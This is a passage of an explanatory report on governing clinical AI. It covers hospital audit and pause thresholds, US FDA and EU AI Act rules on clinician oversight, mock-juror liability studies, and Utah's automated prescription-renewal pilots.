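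Someone must have the authority to act on what monitoring finds. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organizations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. Amoei and colleagues recommend naming people who can pause the system and who must order a new audit after any major update. A hospital could tell these people to investigate when an audit finds at least 14 harmful recommendations out of 200, and to pause the affected type of advice when it finds at least 17. They should also pause the advice if there is a credible report that it caused severe harm, without waiting for the next audit.

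The limit should also reflect how much good the system does. In the 2024 Kenyan review, the system's advice reduced a risk in 118 encounters, and harmful advice reached the final record in 67. With about 75% more harmful advice and everything else unchanged, the system would have added risk as often as it reduced it. This comparison treats all risks as equal, so a few potentially fatal errors could justify a much lower limit.

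A hospital usually has alternatives to switching the whole system off. It can restrict the system to tasks it still does well, or run it without showing clinicians the output, as Penda did, while staff test a repair. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that disabling a safety check can remove protection, and they recommend testing the fallback beforehand. For example, if the prescription checker stops recognizing simvastatin, switching it off would also remove its working warnings about other drugs. The hospital could instead keep it running, restore the old rule for simvastatin and tell every prescriber about the fault.

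## Who is responsible when a clinician follows or overrides the advice?

A doctor can be sued for following an AI system's wrong advice or for rejecting its correct advice. US and EU rules both rely on a clinician who can review and reject the advice, and neither sets a maximum error rate. In experiments, mock jurors blamed a radiologist more often for missing a brain bleed if an AI system had spotted it. Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which software renews prescriptions and physicians eventually check only a sample.

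### US rules on decision support

The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, a law called the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued three weeks earlier, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

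- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

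To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. A warning about clarithromycin and simvastatin would normally qualify for the exemption, because the FDA lists drug interaction warnings among its examples. The agency also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

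The FDA is stricter about software used for urgent decisions. It would not enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Clinicians in a hurry have too little time to review the advice, and the FDA expects more automation bias in those cases. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

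The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, but the planted-error trial showed that they can miss serious errors even when they have time to look for them. A language model that gives harmful advice in 8% of visits could qualify if it explained its reasons well enough, and the FDA would then not assess its accuracy before hospitals started using it.

### Human oversight in the EU

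Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

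Most software sold in the EU to guide diagnosis or treatment is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The developer has to enable clinicians to review the advice, but this does not exempt the software, whereas in the United States it can. A general chatbot that its maker does not sell for medical use can fall outside these rules, even if doctors consult it every day.

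Medical device makers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies it to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2, 2028. Software for sorting emergency patients is on a separate list. Its original date was August 2, 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying that until as late as December 2, 2027. Without the delay, Article 14 would already apply to that software.

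Article 14 has a gap similar to the one in the US guidance. A developer can add a warning about automation bias and an override button, but neither proves that clinicians will catch the model's errors.

### Can clinicians be the last safeguard?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the *BMJ* that requiring a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention. Under this requirement, they must also judge systems whose workings they cannot see and decide whether each output suits the patient. This makes them the final guarantors of the software's safety, although nobody has shown that they can reliably detect its errors.

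In the thyroid example described earlier, a doctor who overrides the AI tool may be liable for the delay in treatment if the growth turns out to be cancer. The doctor is responsible for how they respond to each warning, even though the developer decided how readily the tool gives them.

The 2024 review in Kenya supports the claim that clinicians are not a failsafe. But even a check that stops only 42% of harmful advice is worth having, because removing it without improving the software would let all the harmful advice through. The claim is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on clinician review alone than against having clinician review at all.

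Clinicians can also find out information the software lacks, such as whether Anna Berg would accept a different antibiotic. Patients may want a person to be answerable too. Respondents to the Danish survey cared more about whether a physician remained responsible than about how far the system outperformed doctors.

The American Medical Association (AMA) insists in its August 2026 framework that physicians remain central to care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). It also opposes licensing AI as a physician, a policy described in the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The AMA represents doctors, who have an obvious interest in keeping this role, but that doesn't weaken the argument about missing information.

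### How mock jurors assign blame

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested whether an AI system's findings change how people judge a radiologist (summarized in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it.

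The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the first case, so the AI's correct warning led almost 23 more jurors in every 100 to side against the radiologist. In the second case, a patient died after a radiologist missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided against the radiologist, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

In the brain bleed case, half of the participants blamed the radiologist even though the AI had also found no bleed, so for doctors who accept wrong advice, pointing to the AI's output is a limited defense.

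Jurors see only the cases that went badly. If one in ten scans flagged by an AI system contains a bleed, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is right nine times out of ten, but only a patient whose bleed was missed has a reason to sue over the dismissal. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, perhaps because knowing it reminded them that many warnings are false.

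How the radiologist works may also affect blame. In a second experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a similar missed brain bleed. They were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan twice than one who had read it once. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, cautions that a second reading may not reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. Second readings also take time that many radiologists do not have.

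People who read a short summary may decide differently from a jury that hears expert witnesses and deliberates. Few real verdicts exist to compare with these results. Richard Anderson, who heads a large US malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He warns that doctors can also face legal risk if they follow AI advice that departs from the accepted standard of care.

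### How fear of lawsuits could distort override data

Bernstein worries that doctors will practice "defensive medicine", ordering extra scans and tests to protect themselves. This would change the override rate even if the software stayed the same. In the following invented example, an AI system gives 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct:

| | Little fear of lawsuits | Strong fear of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
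| **False warnings overridden** | 80 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| **Correct warnings overridden** | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Total overrides** | 82 | 46 |
| **Patients with needless follow-up** | 10 | 45 |

When fear of lawsuits influences doctors, they find one more real case but order 35 more needless follow-ups. The override rate falls from 82% to 46%, so a hospital that tracked only this rate might conclude that the warnings had improved. A system that learned from overrides would also get less feedback about its false warnings.

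Fear of a lawsuit may lead doctors to override a system that recommends less care. If it advises against a scan, a doctor may order the scan anyway, because an unnecessary scan is less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Doctors might also reject good advice that is newer than the accepted standard of care. Hospitals could look for this pattern by calculating separate override rates for advice to do more and advice to do less.

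Doctors may also become less honest about the reasons they record. A log showing that a doctor closed a warning after two seconds helps a hospital find alert fatigue, but it could also help a lawyer prove negligence. A doctor who expects this may choose whichever reason sounds safest, or avoid asking a chatbot for an opinion that she might have to explain later. The experiments measured how jurors react, not what doctors do, so the size of these effects is unknown.

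### Duties for developers and hospitals

One alternative is to give each party responsibility for what it controls:

| | What it controls | Possible duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | How often the advice is wrong or incomplete | Test every update, publish error rates, insure against harm |
| **Hospital** | Which tasks use the system and how much time clinicians have | Audit the advice, train staff, switch off unsafe functions |
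| **Clinician** | What to ask the patient and whether to act | Check what is possible during the visit, record reasons for overrides |

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for state and federal laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Johns Hopkins researchers whom Bettelheim cites found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

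Shielding doctors from all liability would give them less reason to check the model's advice, because people tolerate more errors when they bear less of the harm. A narrower protection could cover only errors that a careful doctor would probably have missed in the time available. That would also fit better with the AMA's view that doctors should stay in charge.

Making developers liable for everything also has drawbacks. A developer cannot know that Berg stopped taking simvastatin if nobody updated her record, and the cost of insurance might keep useful tools out of small clinics. But a developer can correct an error for every hospital that uses its software, while a doctor can catch it only one patient at a time. It is reasonable for the developer to pay for errors it could have found by testing.

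### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah allows some companies to move gradually towards prescription renewals that no physician reviews individually. The best-known pilot, run by Doctronic, began in January 2026. It covers about 190 medicines and patients pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The software can renew existing prescriptions but cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

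Simvastatin is on the list. If Berg lived in Utah, she would prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The software would look for a more recent prescription and ask about side effects, allergies and her other medicines. It would then approve the renewal or pass the case to a physician.

The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases of review. A second company, Legion, renews psychiatric medicines under similar terms, but its conditions for moving on include numbers, which the Utah Department of Commerce lists in a fact sheet:

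| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician reviews each case before the prescription is sent** | First 250 patients, no pass mark stated | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
| **Physician reviews each case afterwards** | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark stated | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| **Physician reviews a sample** | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

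Legion can therefore have at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests and 9 in the next 1,000. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first test by luck about 13% of the time. The second test is stricter, and even a system with a true rate of 98.5% would pass it only about 7% of the time.

A 99% agreement rate does not establish safety, however, because it could come from excellent software or from inattentive physicians. The pass mark also counts all disagreements equally, whether they concern a missing detail or a fatal drug combination. Even if none of the 1,250 reviewed renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 400.

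Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended in the first five months. The figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. This second review covered only renewals the first physician had not approved, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

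A 98% pass mark may also be higher than physicians could reach. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. If two physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, a physician would also fail Legion's test.

About seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so a physician was approving every renewal. In the early data, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, but Nonalgorithmic cites state data showing that it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September.

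In April, 11 of the 14 members of the medical board asked the state to suspend the program. Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the program was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision, but that argument will no longer apply once the reviews stop.

The contract shifts some responsibility away from doctors. The state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and injured patients can still sue. The US exemption for decision support does not cover software that advises patients directly, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*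 (2026).

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals by adding a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The Cicero Institute, a policy group, wants states to go much further and license companies whose AI can diagnose and prescribe without supervision of each case. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes the institute's model bill, earlier versions of which failed in Idaho and Iowa.

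Under the bill, a company would get a full license once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Legion, by contrast, needs physicians to agree with at least 246 of its first 250 decisions before it can send a prescription without prior review.
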